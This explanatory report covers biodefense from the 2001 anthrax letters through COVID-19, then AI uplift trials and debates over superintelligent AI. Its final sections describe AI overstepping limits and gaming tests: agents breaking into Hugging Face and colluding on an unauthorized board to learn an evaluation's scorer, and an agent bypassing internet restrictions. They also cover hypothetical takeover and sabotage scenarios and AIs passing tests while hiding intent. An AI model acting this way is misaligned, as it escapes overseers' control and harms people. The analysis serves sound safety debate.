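In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the letters killed five people and sickened 17 others. Doctors mistook the first skin infections for spider bites and other minor complaints. Investigators suspected terrorism only in early October, more than two weeks after the first postmark, once a Florida hospital had diagnosed inhaled anthrax in two employees of a publishing company. Spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and the main sorting center in Washington stayed closed for 26 months.

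About 10,000 people who might have inhaled spores took antibiotics. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, and common antibiotics work against it if patients take them early. The attack was therefore a much easier test of defenses than the self-replicating plague Joy feared would be.

The FBI concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. In 2007 it traced the spores to a flask that Ivins had created and maintained. He had worked alone in the laboratory late at night before each mailing, which was unusual for him. He died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him. His alleged motive was fear that the government would end its anthrax vaccine program, on which he had worked for more than 20 years. After the attacks, the program was "suddenly rejuvenated", according to the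 Justice Department.

No court heard the case, and outside scientists found the laboratory evidence weaker than the government had claimed. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found the genetic results consistent with Ivins's flask, but said they did not prove the connection. Some of the shared mutations might have arisen independently, a possibility the FBI had not thoroughly examined. Someone would also have had to grow a new batch from the flask, which could have taken from two days to several months. The committee could not tell how much skill this required.

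The committee's chair, Alice Gast, told reporters that the evidence was "not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011). The committee did not review the police work and took no position on Ivins's guilt. The FBI replied that its case had always rested on the whole investigation (Department of Justice, *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review of Scientific Approaches*).

### The risk inside defensive research

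Even if Ivins was innocent, the spores almost certainly descended from a research collection. They belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and sent to the Army laboratory. That laboratory later shared the strain with others. Nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of it. The material, and probably the expertise, came from legal laboratories working on defense, whereas Kurzweil had warned that a ban would leave deadly expertise to terrorists working underground.

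A larger defensive program gives more people access to dangerous organisms. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing it in a given year. With 1,000 such people, the chance of an attack is about 1 percent a year, and with 10,000 it is nearly 10 percent. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that the number of American high-containment laboratories registered to handle the most dangerous agents roughly tripled between 2004 and 2008.

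The danger of working with pathogens is an argument for choosing defenses carefully rather than giving them up. Developing a vaccine against anthrax requires people to work with anthrax, while masks, ventilation and faster drug trials do not require anyone to keep a virulent organism and add almost nothing to an attacker's options.

### Kurzweil's program and Project BioShield

Eighteen months after the anthrax letters, Kurzweil told Congress that biodefense was "quite clearly a race". In his testimony and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he called for faster approval of countermeasures, antiviral drugs, worldwide monitoring for new pathogens, and stronger international bodies. He wanted antivirals that worked against many viruses, because defenders would "not have time to develop specific countermeasures for each new challenge".

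The American government began with specific countermeasures. President Bush proposed Project BioShield in 2003 and signed it into law in July 2004. Drug companies had little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a treatment for a disease that hardly anyone catches. Under BioShield, the health department could promise to buy a product at a fixed price up to ten years before it was ready, if the company managed to develop it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* explains that the department could do this only for threats the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had formally identified, such as anthrax, smallpox and Ebola. It therefore could not promise to buy a treatment for an unknown virus.

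Congress provided $5.6 billion for the first ten years but later withdrew $2.3 billion of it, mostly to pay for earlier stages of drug development. The table shows some of the purchases, with the cost per dose calculated from the Research Service's figures.

| Product | Contract | Doses ordered | Cost per dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing anthrax vaccine | $700 million | 29 million | $24 |
| Smallpox vaccine for people who cannot take the standard one | $652 million | 24 million | $27 |
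| Smallpox antiviral | $433 million | 1.7 million | $255 |
| Anthrax antibody treatment | $530 million | 125,000 | $4,240 |
| VaxGen's new anthrax vaccine | $878 million | 75 million | $12 (none delivered) |

The VaxGen contract was BioShield's first and largest. VaxGen was a small company whose anthrax vaccine was still at an early stage, yet it had to deliver the first 25 million doses within two years. Officials told auditors they had been 80 to 90 percent confident of success, but GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) found this was a subjective impression. VaxGen lacked experts in keeping a vaccine stable, and regulators worked out their requirements for emergency use only after the company had signed. In December 2006, the government canceled the contract after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to let VaxGen begin its next trial because the vaccine was unstable (CIDRAP News,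 *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract*, 2006).

Later contracts did better. *Project BioShield Act at 20 Years* (2024), by the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), puts spending at more than $12 billion over two decades. BioShield supported 39 products, of which three already had FDA approval and another 22 have gained it since. Doctors have used BioShield products against mpox, natural cases of botulism, and Ebola in Africa. These are real benefits, although none came from stopping a large attack.

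A stockpile also keeps costing money after it is bought. GAO calculated in 2007 that more than $100 million worth of anthrax vaccine could expire unused each year unless the health department shared its stock with the military, which vaccinates troops regularly. ASPR (2026) estimated that the United States needed $66.9 billion for medical countermeasures from 2025 to 2029, and that proposed funding would fall $33.5 billion short. The estimate ignores competing priorities, so it is closer to a wish list than a budget, but a shortfall of half is still large.

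The most useful part of the 2004 law for new threats may have been the power it gave the health secretary to authorize an unapproved product in an emergency if its likely benefits outweighed its risks. The FDA had also started accepting animal evidence for some treatments that researchers could not ethically test on people. Both changes at least partly met Kurzweil's demand for faster approval, years before a pandemic tested them.

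### BioWatch

The government began BioWatch, its first attempt at pathogen monitoring, in 2003. Its collectors draw air through filters on rooftops, in subways and at airports in more than 30 American cities. Workers pick up the filters by hand, and laboratories test them for a short list of agents. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) gives the time to detection as 12 to 36 hours and the annual budget as about $87 million.

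BioWatch produced 149 false positives between 2003 and 2014, or about one a month, according to GAO figures reported by the public radio broadcaster WRVO (2015). The Los Angeles Times (2012) described tense deliberations among officials over how to respond to such alarms. These decisions are hard partly because any given alarm is probably false. If a real attack came once every 20 years and BioWatch always detected it, only about one alarm in 250 would be real. It would be sensible for officials to wait for more evidence, but waiting would use up the time BioWatch was supposed to save.

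DHS said the system could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but GAO found no reliable basis for this claim. Nobody can release live anthrax in a city to test the equipment, so DHS had relied on test chambers, simulated agents and computer models. It had never combined the results into an overall assessment.

Attempts to replace BioWatch have gone badly. One replacement would have analyzed the air automatically in less than six hours, but its estimated lifetime cost rose from $2.1 billion in 2009 to $5.8 billion in 2011, according to the trade journal DomPrep, and DHS canceled it in 2014. The next plan relied on sensors that can mistake pollen, soil or diesel exhaust for a biological agent. DHS hoped software would filter out these mistakes, but GAO's *Biodefense* pointed out that nobody had developed such software for use in a city. DHS later paused that program, according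 to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*. In July 2026, DHS was offering another $35 million for BioWatch operations (DHS 2026).

BioWatch could not have detected COVID-19, which was not on its list of threats to test for and did not begin with germs released into the air over an American city. Doctors noticed both the 2001 anthrax attack and the new disease in Wuhan because patients came to them with unusual pneumonia.

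### A vaccine in less than a year

COVID-19 was the first pandemic to test most of Kurzweil's program at once. Chinese scientists, working with an Australian colleague, published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020. By January 13, the American company Moderna and government researchers had settled on the sequence for a vaccine. The vaccine used messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs cells to make a harmless piece of the virus so that the immune system can learn to recognize it.

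Moderna designed its vaccine in two days, took another 63 to prepare for the first human trial, and gave the first volunteer a dose on March 16. Testing and review took 277 more days, and the FDA authorized the vaccine on December 18. Britain had authorized a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on December 2, 326 days after the genome was published. New vaccines had usually taken many years to develop.

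The design was quick because much of the work was already done. While studying MERS, a related disease, researchers had learned how to hold the coronavirus's spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognize. Lalani and colleagues (2023), in the medical journal *BMJ*, found that the American government invested at least $337 million in the relevant research before the pandemic, then spent more than $31 billion on developing and buying the mRNA vaccines. Like BioShield, this spending guaranteed a market. But the government paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and it backed several, so a single failure like VaxGen's would not have ended the program.

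Companies still ran large trials, but they also saved time by overlapping stages that they would normally have run in sequence, and the FDA saved time by reviewing data as they arrived. The trials could not show whether a vaccine worked until enough unvaccinated volunteers had fallen ill, which took only a few months because infections were so common. Defenders could not run such a trial for a pathogen that an attacker has not yet released, so the 2020 schedule does not show how quickly they could prove that a vaccine works before an attack.

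### Most of the deaths came later

The World Health Organization estimates that there were about 4.5 million more deaths than expected in 2020 and about 10.4 million more in 2021, including people who died because the pandemic disrupted other care. The 2021 deaths, about 70 percent of the two-year total, came after Britain had authorized the first vaccine. Researchers had designed a vaccine within days, but most of the world waited much longer for doses.

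Estimates of how many lives COVID-19 vaccines saved vary widely. Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, used a model fitted to excess deaths and estimated 19.8 million in the first year alone. Ioannidis and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA Health Forum*, estimated about 2.5 million from 2020 to 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4 million to 4 million. These estimates depend heavily on how deadly the virus would have been to unvaccinated people and how long protection lasted. Even the lowest figure would make the vaccines one of the most valuable medical defenses ever built, but the first estimate is almost eight times the second, so neither justifies a precise claim.

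Supply was the first obstacle to vaccination. By the end of 2021, more than half the world's people had received at least one dose, but in low-income countries fewer than one in ten had. Rich governments had bought most of the early production. Watson and colleagues estimated that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met WHO's target of vaccinating 40 percent of its population by the end of that year.

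Many people refused Covid-19 vaccines even where doses were plentiful. The American health research group KFF estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 deaths among American adults between June 2021 and March 2022. Kurzweil had treated biodefense as a problem of research money and regulation. He did not plan for people refusing a vaccine, although computer users had for years left free security updates uninstalled.

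### Tests and masks

Testing failed earlier and for simpler reasons. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent test kits to American laboratories in early February 2020, but many laboratories could not use them because one component gave unreliable results. Hospitals and universities could have made their own tests, but once the government declared an emergency, the FDA required them to obtain emergency authorization first. It did not relax this rule until February 29. South Korea had authorized a commercial test on February 4 and was soon testing more than 10,000 people a day.

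The emergency powers that brought vaccines into use quickly also helped delay the tests. Emergency approval is faster than the ordinary process for a new drug, but it was an additional step for laboratories that would normally have needed no approval.

The mask shortage had even less to do with a lack of technology. The US government had released about 85 million high-filtration masks from its stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them. In March 2020, officials said the stockpile held about 1 percent of the 3.5 billion masks health workers might need in a severe pandemic. The CDC did not recommend face coverings for the general public until April, and the WHO did not do so until June.

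Ordinary masks gave modest protection. In the largest randomized trial, Abaluck and colleagues (2022) ran a campaign in about 600 villages in Bangladesh that raised the share of people wearing masks properly from 13 percent to 42 percent and reduced confirmed infections with symptoms by about 9 percent. Because fewer than half of people wore masks properly, and the masks were mostly cloth or surgical, the trial provides little evidence about what well-fitted respirators could do if nearly everyone wore them. Such respirators are among the few defenses that governments could stockpile against an unknown airborne pathogen.

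### Antiviral drugs

Kurzweil told Congress in 2003 that researchers were "close to developing more generalized antiviral technologies". More than twenty years later, doctors have no drug that works against most viruses the way some antibiotics work against many bacteria. A virus uses the machinery of the cell it infects, so it has few parts of its own for a drug to target, and those parts differ greatly between virus families.

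He and Joy had placed some hope in RNA interference, a way of silencing chosen genes. It has produced new medicines since 2018, but the approved ones have mostly treated inherited and metabolic diseases.

The FDA authorized Paxlovid, the best antiviral of the pandemic, in December 2021, almost two years after the virus's genome was published and a year after vaccines became available. In Pfizer's trial, it cut hospitalizations and deaths by almost 90 percent among unvaccinated people at high risk who started it within days of their first symptoms. Pfizer developed it from a compound it had made after the 2003 SARS outbreak, so earlier research helped here as well. But Paxlovid blocks an enzyme specific to coronaviruses and would be useless against influenza. Remdesivir, an older antiviral, was available by May 2020 but did little to reduce deaths in WHO's trial, the largest of the drug.

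In the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, a cheap steroid saved more lives than any new antiviral. Britain's RECOVERY trial found in June 2020 that dexamethasone, a decades-old drug that calms an overactive immune system, reduced deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators. Within weeks, the trial's organizers had set up a simple protocol that busy hospitals could follow to compare existing drugs on thousands of patients.

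Of Kurzweil's four requests, the one for antiviral drugs remains the furthest from being met. In 2022, the NIH committed $577 million to research centers that would develop antivirals against several families of viruses with pandemic potential. It ended their funding in March 2025 on the grounds that the COVID-19 pandemic was over.

### International bodies and the 100 Days Mission

Governments and charities founded the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in 2017 to pay for vaccines that companies had no commercial reason to develop. In 2021, the British government and CEPI promoted the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have vaccines ready for authorization and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The plan set the same deadline for tests and treatments.

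Barnsley and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated that meeting the 100-day target in 2020 would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths. Adding better manufacturing and health services in poorer countries raised the figure to about 11 million. Both estimates come from a model that assumes the vaccine would have worked as well as the one that took 326 days.

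Two outbreaks in Uganda of Sudan virus, a relative of the more common Ebola virus, show that such speed depends on having made a vaccine beforehand. In 2022, trial vaccines arrived 79 days after officials declared the outbreak, when there were no longer enough cases to test them. When the virus returned in January 2025, health workers began vaccinating patients' contacts within four days because doses of an experimental vaccine were already in the country. But a vaccine can be made beforehand only for a threat that somebody has anticipated. A vaccine ready in 100 days would also still be too late, Esvelt argues, for a fast-spreading virus released in many cities.

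The formal institutions have grown stronger in some ways and weaker in others. In May 2025, WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but left the hardest issue, how countries would share pathogen samples and the resulting vaccines, to a separate annex. The United States, which had spent more on biodefense than any other country, took no part in the final negotiations. It also rejected the latest changes to the rules under which countries report outbreaks, and in January 2026 it formally left WHO, the main international organization that Kurzweil's plan would have strengthened.

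The United States also cut support for mRNA vaccines, the fastest kind to develop. In May 2025, the health department canceled Moderna's contracts for an mRNA vaccine against bird flu, worth up to $766 million. That August, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced the end of 22 more mRNA projects, worth nearly $500 million. He said that mRNA vaccines did not protect well against infections of the upper airways and that the money should go to "safer, broader" alternatives. The vaccines do prevent infection poorly once the virus has changed, but they have still reduced severe illness, and vaccines grown from whole viruses usually take longer to redesign. CEPI later agreed to pay up to $54 million toward a late-stage trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine, which kept that project going but did not replace the American program.

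### Monitoring sewage and cleaning air

In 2005, Kurzweil proposed random blood tests around the world to look for unknown pathogens, but nobody built that system. Sewage has proved more practical to test, since one bottle can represent thousands of people without any of them visiting a clinic. The CDC created a national wastewater surveillance system in September 2020. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone in the city was paralyzed, and health authorities offered an extra vaccine dose to children aged one to nine.

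Most wastewater tests look for a particular virus, so, like BioWatch, they cannot detect anything new. Metagenomic sequencing avoids this problem by reading a sample of all the genetic material present. It must read many fragments because nearly everything in sewage is harmless. If one fragment in ten million comes from a new virus, a laboratory that reads a billion fragments can expect to find about 100 fragments of it, while one that reads ten million will probably find one or none. Someone must also recognize that an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that Esvelt helped start, is testing this approach on American sewage, but it covers only a small part of the world.

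Air cleaning can work before anyone has identified the pathogen. Far-UVC lamps emit ultraviolet light of about 222 nanometers, which damages microbes but hardly penetrates human skin, so the lamps can stay on while people are in the room. Eadie and colleagues (2022) continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber and found that the lamps reduced live bacteria in the air by about 98 percent. Ventilation would have needed to replace the air about 184 times an hour to do as well, whereas hospitals typically aim for 6 to 12.

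Lamps that clean the air in a test chamber may not reduce infections in practice, because people also catch diseases at close range and in rooms without lamps. A randomized trial published in 2025 tested more conventional ultraviolet devices in shared areas of South Australian care homes. It found no significant reduction in its main measure of respiratory infections, although a secondary analysis suggested a modest benefit over time. Far-UVC lamps also produce some ozone, which is harmful in poorly ventilated rooms. The lamps remain uncommon. In 2023 the American engineers' society ASHRAE published a standard for reducing airborne infection, but most building owners have no duty to follow it.

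### Whether AI helps novices

All of these defenses were planned for a world where few people could make a dangerous virus. AI could change that if it gives novices the skill they lack. Language models already do well on written tests. In SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (2025), OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44 percent of difficult laboratory questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialties.

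AI models can help people write better plans for acquiring biological weapons. In a trial described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), plans written with the model's help scored an average of 63 percent, while those written using only the internet averaged 25 percent. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards, partly because it could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help attackers.

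A novice with a plan still has to carry it out in a laboratory, where they may contaminate a sample or mishandle cells without knowing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports the first large randomized trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The research group Active Site assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Over eight weeks, they attempted harmless tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

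About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of the internet group, a difference of one person. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent. None of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the data were compatible with multipliers from about 0.75 to more than 2.5.

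The result is reassuring about novices using the models of mid-2025 but much less informative about anyone else. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect on completion. The participants had limited time and no criminal purpose, and some may not have known how to prompt a model well. A trained biologist who needs help with one unfamiliar technique might gain more, or might need no help. Developers have replaced the models several times since the trial ended in August 2025, and by October 2026 nobody had published a comparable laboratory trial of the newer ones.

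## Why the defensive strategy had no answer to superintelligent AI

A language model that coaches a novice attacker is still a tool used by a person. The last danger on Joy's list was a machine that exceeds human intelligence and acts on its own goals. Kurzweil had proposed antiviral drugs against engineered germs and police nanomachines against gray goo, but he admitted he had no comparable defense against such a machine.

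### Kurzweil's concession

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, ended his chapter on the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) with a list of defensive measures, from antiviral research to better intelligence work. In the last item he conceded that the others "will be inadequate to deal with the danger from pathological R (strong AI)". He thought no purely technical strategy would work, because a greater intelligence will always find a way around whatever a lesser one devises. Even the broadcast architecture relies on machines being too simple to try to evade it.

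Instead, he proposed influencing what the machines would value. He hoped they would reflect liberty, tolerance, and respect for knowledge and diversity, and he thought the best way to achieve this was to foster those values in human society. He expected these values to carry over to AI for two reasons. In an open market, buyers would accept or reject each small step in AI, so developers would have to respect widely held values. People would also merge with the technology, which would then share their values "because it will be us". He acknowledged that the plan was vague.

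Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when failures quickly and visibly harm customers, as in aviation, and badly when the harm is slow, hidden or falls on other people. He expects many of the harms of superintelligent AI to stay hidden in the models for a long time. Buyers could not tell a harmless AI from one that behaved well only as long as people could switch it off, so the two would sell equally well.

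The hope of merging depends on the order of events. If developers build strong AI in data centers before anyone can connect a brain closely to it, the AI will not be "us" at the critical time. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), thought this order very likely, because copying a human brain into a computer and improving it would take far more computing power, and probably far better cognitive science, than building an AI. Events up to 2026 fit his view. The strongest AI systems run in data centers, while brain implants mostly help a small number of paralyzed patients control a computer or speak. Even a successful merger would not settle whose values count, and Kurzweil acknowledged that people do not agree on what their values should be.

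His concession also weakens his plan for nanotechnology. The chapter ends with an imaginary conversation in which he promises that strong AI will keep defenses ahead of hostile nanomachines. "Assuming it's on our side," another character replies, and Kurzweil agrees. He also admits that a hacker might turn the nanotechnological immune system into a destroyer. A hostile AI would presumably be a very good hacker, so building a planetary immune system could give it a weapon it would not otherwise have.

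In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil was more specific. He discussed technical methods that AI researchers had since proposed, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, and expected AI to help people solve the problem. He still emphasized improving human institutions most.

### Where the comparison with an immune system fails

An immune system works when the defender is at least as capable as the threat. Analysts could defeat computer viruses by studying them, because the viruses were short, fixed programs that could not study the analysts in return. Superintelligent AI would reverse this advantage. Kurzweil's "always" is too strong, since even a superintelligence could not beat a careful player at tic-tac-toe. But the rules of that game are fixed and fully known, whereas real networks, laboratories and police forces have weaknesses that nobody has thought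 of, as well as employees whom an AI could bribe or fool.

Drexler had counted on automated engineers that worked a million times faster than people to help the defenders design their shield, but Yudkowsky gave the same advantage to the attacker. At that speed, a machine would have about 19,000 years of thinking time in a week. In the scenario he sketched, it designs proteins, has a commercial laboratory make them, and uses them to build molecular machinery that can build better machinery. Screening DNA orders would hinder it, but Yudkowsky expected a capable AI to try another route whenever one was blocked. He stressed that this scenario was only what he himself could think of.

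Part of his scenario has since come true. The program AlphaFold 2 and its successors predict the shapes of many proteins well enough to help designers, but nobody has built the molecular machinery. This suggests that predicting protein shapes was not the main obstacle. The lack of such machinery is weak evidence against his larger argument, because AlphaFold is a narrow tool that does not plan.

Defenders also need practice, which antivirus programmers got from early viruses that did little harm. But Kurzweil himself cited Yudkowsky's warning that nobody can recall a self-improving AI, so its designers have to "get it right the first time". If AI improves gradually, weaker systems give developers some practice, but the lessons will carry over only if stronger systems fail in the same ways. A system that works well in the conditions its designers tested can fail when those conditions change.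 Nobody can safely rehearse the most important change, which would come when an AI grew too strong for people to stop.

The comparison also depends on the threat not planning around the defense. Germs evolve, but they do not study a defense and wait for it to weaken. Freitas expected his monitors to find hostile nanomachines because a growing population is hard to hide. An AI could read about the monitors, behave like a harmless product, and do nothing suspicious until it expected to win, so a long period without incidents would be weak evidence of safety.

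### The difficulty of a narrow prohibition

Fine-grained relinquishment works only if people can remove the dangerous part of a field and keep most of the benefits. The Foresight Institute could do this in nanotechnology because medicine and manufacturing did not need machines that replicate in the wild. AI customers pay for systems that can plan, write software and persuade, and the same abilities would make a hostile system dangerous. A ban on AI that improves AI would be the closest equivalent to Foresight's rule against replication in the wild, but it could also cover the programming assistants that AI companies use every day.

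Nielsen thinks the difficulty is general, because a deep enough understanding of nature can always serve both good and bad ends. His example is Evo 2, a biological model that the Arc Institute trained on about 128,000 genomes. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, so the model is very bad at generating viruses that infect people. Nielsen thinks anyone could quickly undo this by training the model further on the missing viruses. Gene therapy companies would have a good reason to do so because they need viruses that can enter human cells and evade the immune system, and a ban on that knowledge would block their treatments as well as weapons.

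Governments could instead forbid only superintelligent AI and leave weaker systems alone. This would be a form of fine-grained relinquishment, since it is much narrower than giving up AI. But developers would have to stop just when their systems were becoming most useful, so honest companies would lose far more than nanotechnologists lost by giving up free replicators. Inspectors would also need a limit they could measure, and nobody knows at what level of capability an AI becomes impossible to control.

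Yudkowsky doubted that limited AIs could protect anyone unless they were strong enough to stop people from building unlimited ones. Otherwise developers would keep producing new systems until one was superintelligent, just as someone dealing cards from a deck eventually deals the ace of clubs. He sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. One group can speed up a technology by itself, but slowing it down takes most of the people involved. Giving it up usually takes all of them, which he thought was impossible to achieve.

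### Alignment in place of a shield

Yudkowsky wanted to make the AI itself safe instead of building defenses against it. This is now called alignment, the work of getting an AI's goals to match what people want. His earlier *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* had described the design features he thought a benevolent AI would need. By 2008 he thought sharp jumps in machine intelligence were likely. If so, the first system past some threshold could decide the future for everyone, and a single group would have to get its AI's goals right before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard. He thought designers should assume, as a safety margin, that the AI will have unlimited power, and he considered a design wrong if it would hurt people under that assumption.

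Yudkowsky was skeptical of the nanotechnologists' plan to build shields before weapons, because defense usually takes more sophisticated technology than attack. Guns appeared centuries before bulletproof vests, and armies used smallpox as a weapon before anyone had a vaccine. He therefore wanted to solve the problem of AI first and have AI help with nanotechnology, an order Bostrom had also favored in 2002. His examples are selective, since stone walls favored defenders for long periods and vaccination eventually eradicated smallpox. Eradication took almost two centuries from the first vaccine, though, so it hardly shows that defenders can respond quickly.

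The Lifeboat Foundation, which promotes shields against many kinds of catastrophe, came to much the same conclusion about AI. In *AIShield*, Bach, Berleant and Potapov wrote that "The best defense against unfriendly AI is Friendly AI." They proposed building AIs with empathy that would make them feel human pain. This "shield" is a design requirement, so it offers no protection if another developer ignores it.

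Kurzweil's objection to technical strategies does not apply directly to alignment, because an aligned AI would have no reason to break through a barrier meant to stop it from getting what it wants. But the objection does apply to checking whether alignment has worked. People would be judging a system more intelligent than themselves, and a misaligned system would have a strong incentive to pass their tests.

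Nielsen doubts alignment for a different reason. He compares it to trying to make matches safe, when societies actually control fire by making buildings harder to burn. A company may align one system, but somebody else can remove the safeguards from another and use it to discover new weapons. This is a strong objection to relying on alignment to prevent human misuse. It is weaker if Yudkowsky was right about a sharp jump, because one aligned system might then be far enough ahead to stop the rest. But everyone would then depend on whoever controlled that system, which was also the problem with Drexler's leading force.

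### Whether defenses would improve as well

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that other AIs might help people defend themselves against a hostile one. He made this argument against *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030. They spread quietly until almost everyone is infected, and then the AI triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

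In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objected that the leading AI in the AI 2027 scenario becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and even aging by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

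He estimated that better air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate diagnosis and quarantine by 3, and a stronger immune response by 1.5. Together these give a factor of 18, within his overall range of 10 to 20, which he thought would stop even measles. But a person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Dividing the upper figure by 18 leaves 1, which just stops the growth, while dividing it by 10 leaves 1.8, and the outbreak continues. His claim therefore needs a reduction near the top of his range. The factors are rough guesses, and quarantine works only if the tests can detect the germ.

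Buterin did not promise that people would win such a war cleanly, and he left mirror life and tiny killer drones out of his biological argument. He thought a high chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already held a powerful position. The defenses would fail if that AI controlled every police force and army, could hack all the defenses at once, or influenced public opinion so much that nobody wanted to prepare.

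He was unusually optimistic about defending against hacking. Developers with excellent tools for finding flaws can find them all before releasing a program, as in the last stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's example. His evidence that software is heading that way was a survey of bug rates compiled by an AI research tool, which is weak support for such a strong claim. He proposed that people guard against manipulation by using AI advisers loyal only to them. An adviser slightly weaker than the manipulator might be good enough, and at first only officials, programmers and other decision-makers would need one.

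Kokotajlo (2025) replied the next day in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, asking where the loyal advisers would come from, since nobody in the scenario ever learns to make an AI loyal to anyone. He imagined the leading company absorbing or crushing its rivals, while the main Chinese developer races just as hard and ends up with misaligned AIs too. He also thought secure networks would not save a country from a much larger army of robots. Abram Demski, another researcher, added that the allied AIs would be building the defensive technologies and could build them badly on purpose.

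Tom Davidson was more hopeful and thought people could catch this kind of sabotage. They could ask an AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts separately. If the AI missed an excellent idea that the experts had found, its developers would have reason to be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that enough people would agree on what the omission meant. Davidson's test also works only for ideas that human experts can find, so it might expose a moderately capable AI but would become less useful as AIs surpassed the experts.

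Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed over how large a lead matters. Kokotajlo feared that even six months would be too much, and he would have been more optimistic with several companies within three months of each other. Davidson replied that building physical infrastructure takes years, so a rival six months behind could still catch up. Buterin had explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the answer depends on whether progress accelerates. If AI capability doubles every six months, a company six months behind always has half the leader's capability. If progress accelerates until capability doubles every month, the same delay leaves the company with one sixty-fourth of the leader's capability. A single breakthrough could widen the gap even faster.

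A closer race would not guarantee safety. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that several misaligned AIs might join forces against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson answered that people can make deals with AIs too, that one AI could inform on the others, and that courts make human promises more believable. Finnveden doubted that people would offer the AIs enough. This part of the dispute is almost pure speculation, since nobody has seen how such systems would bargain.

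Buterin's reply is a good argument against assuming that humans are certain to lose once a misaligned superintelligence appears. But his plan depends on at least one trustworthy AI that is not far behind the leader, so it does not replace alignment. He accepted that defense is unrealistic if one developer gets far ahead. He also wanted to slow down superintelligent AI, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, because he thought its arrival would be less dangerous in ten years than in three.

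### The return of restraint in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies began to hold back some of their own work. That July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scorer worked.

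These agents were far from superintelligent, and people stopped them, so the episode was the kind of survivable early warning that Kurzweil's model depends on. But the agents also worked together to get around a test, which computer viruses had never done.

OpenAI responded by pausing some of the training for its latest models for two weeks, which it announced on August 18. According to *Path to Astra*, it also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic had found that its own models breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes how Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

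On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress among developers, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Of the three steps, this was the easiest to reconcile with racing, because outside evaluators can inspect a company without slowing it down.

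OpenAI soon announced another, broader pause. An agent in a training run had bypassed internet restrictions on September 20 and questioned an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The company said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

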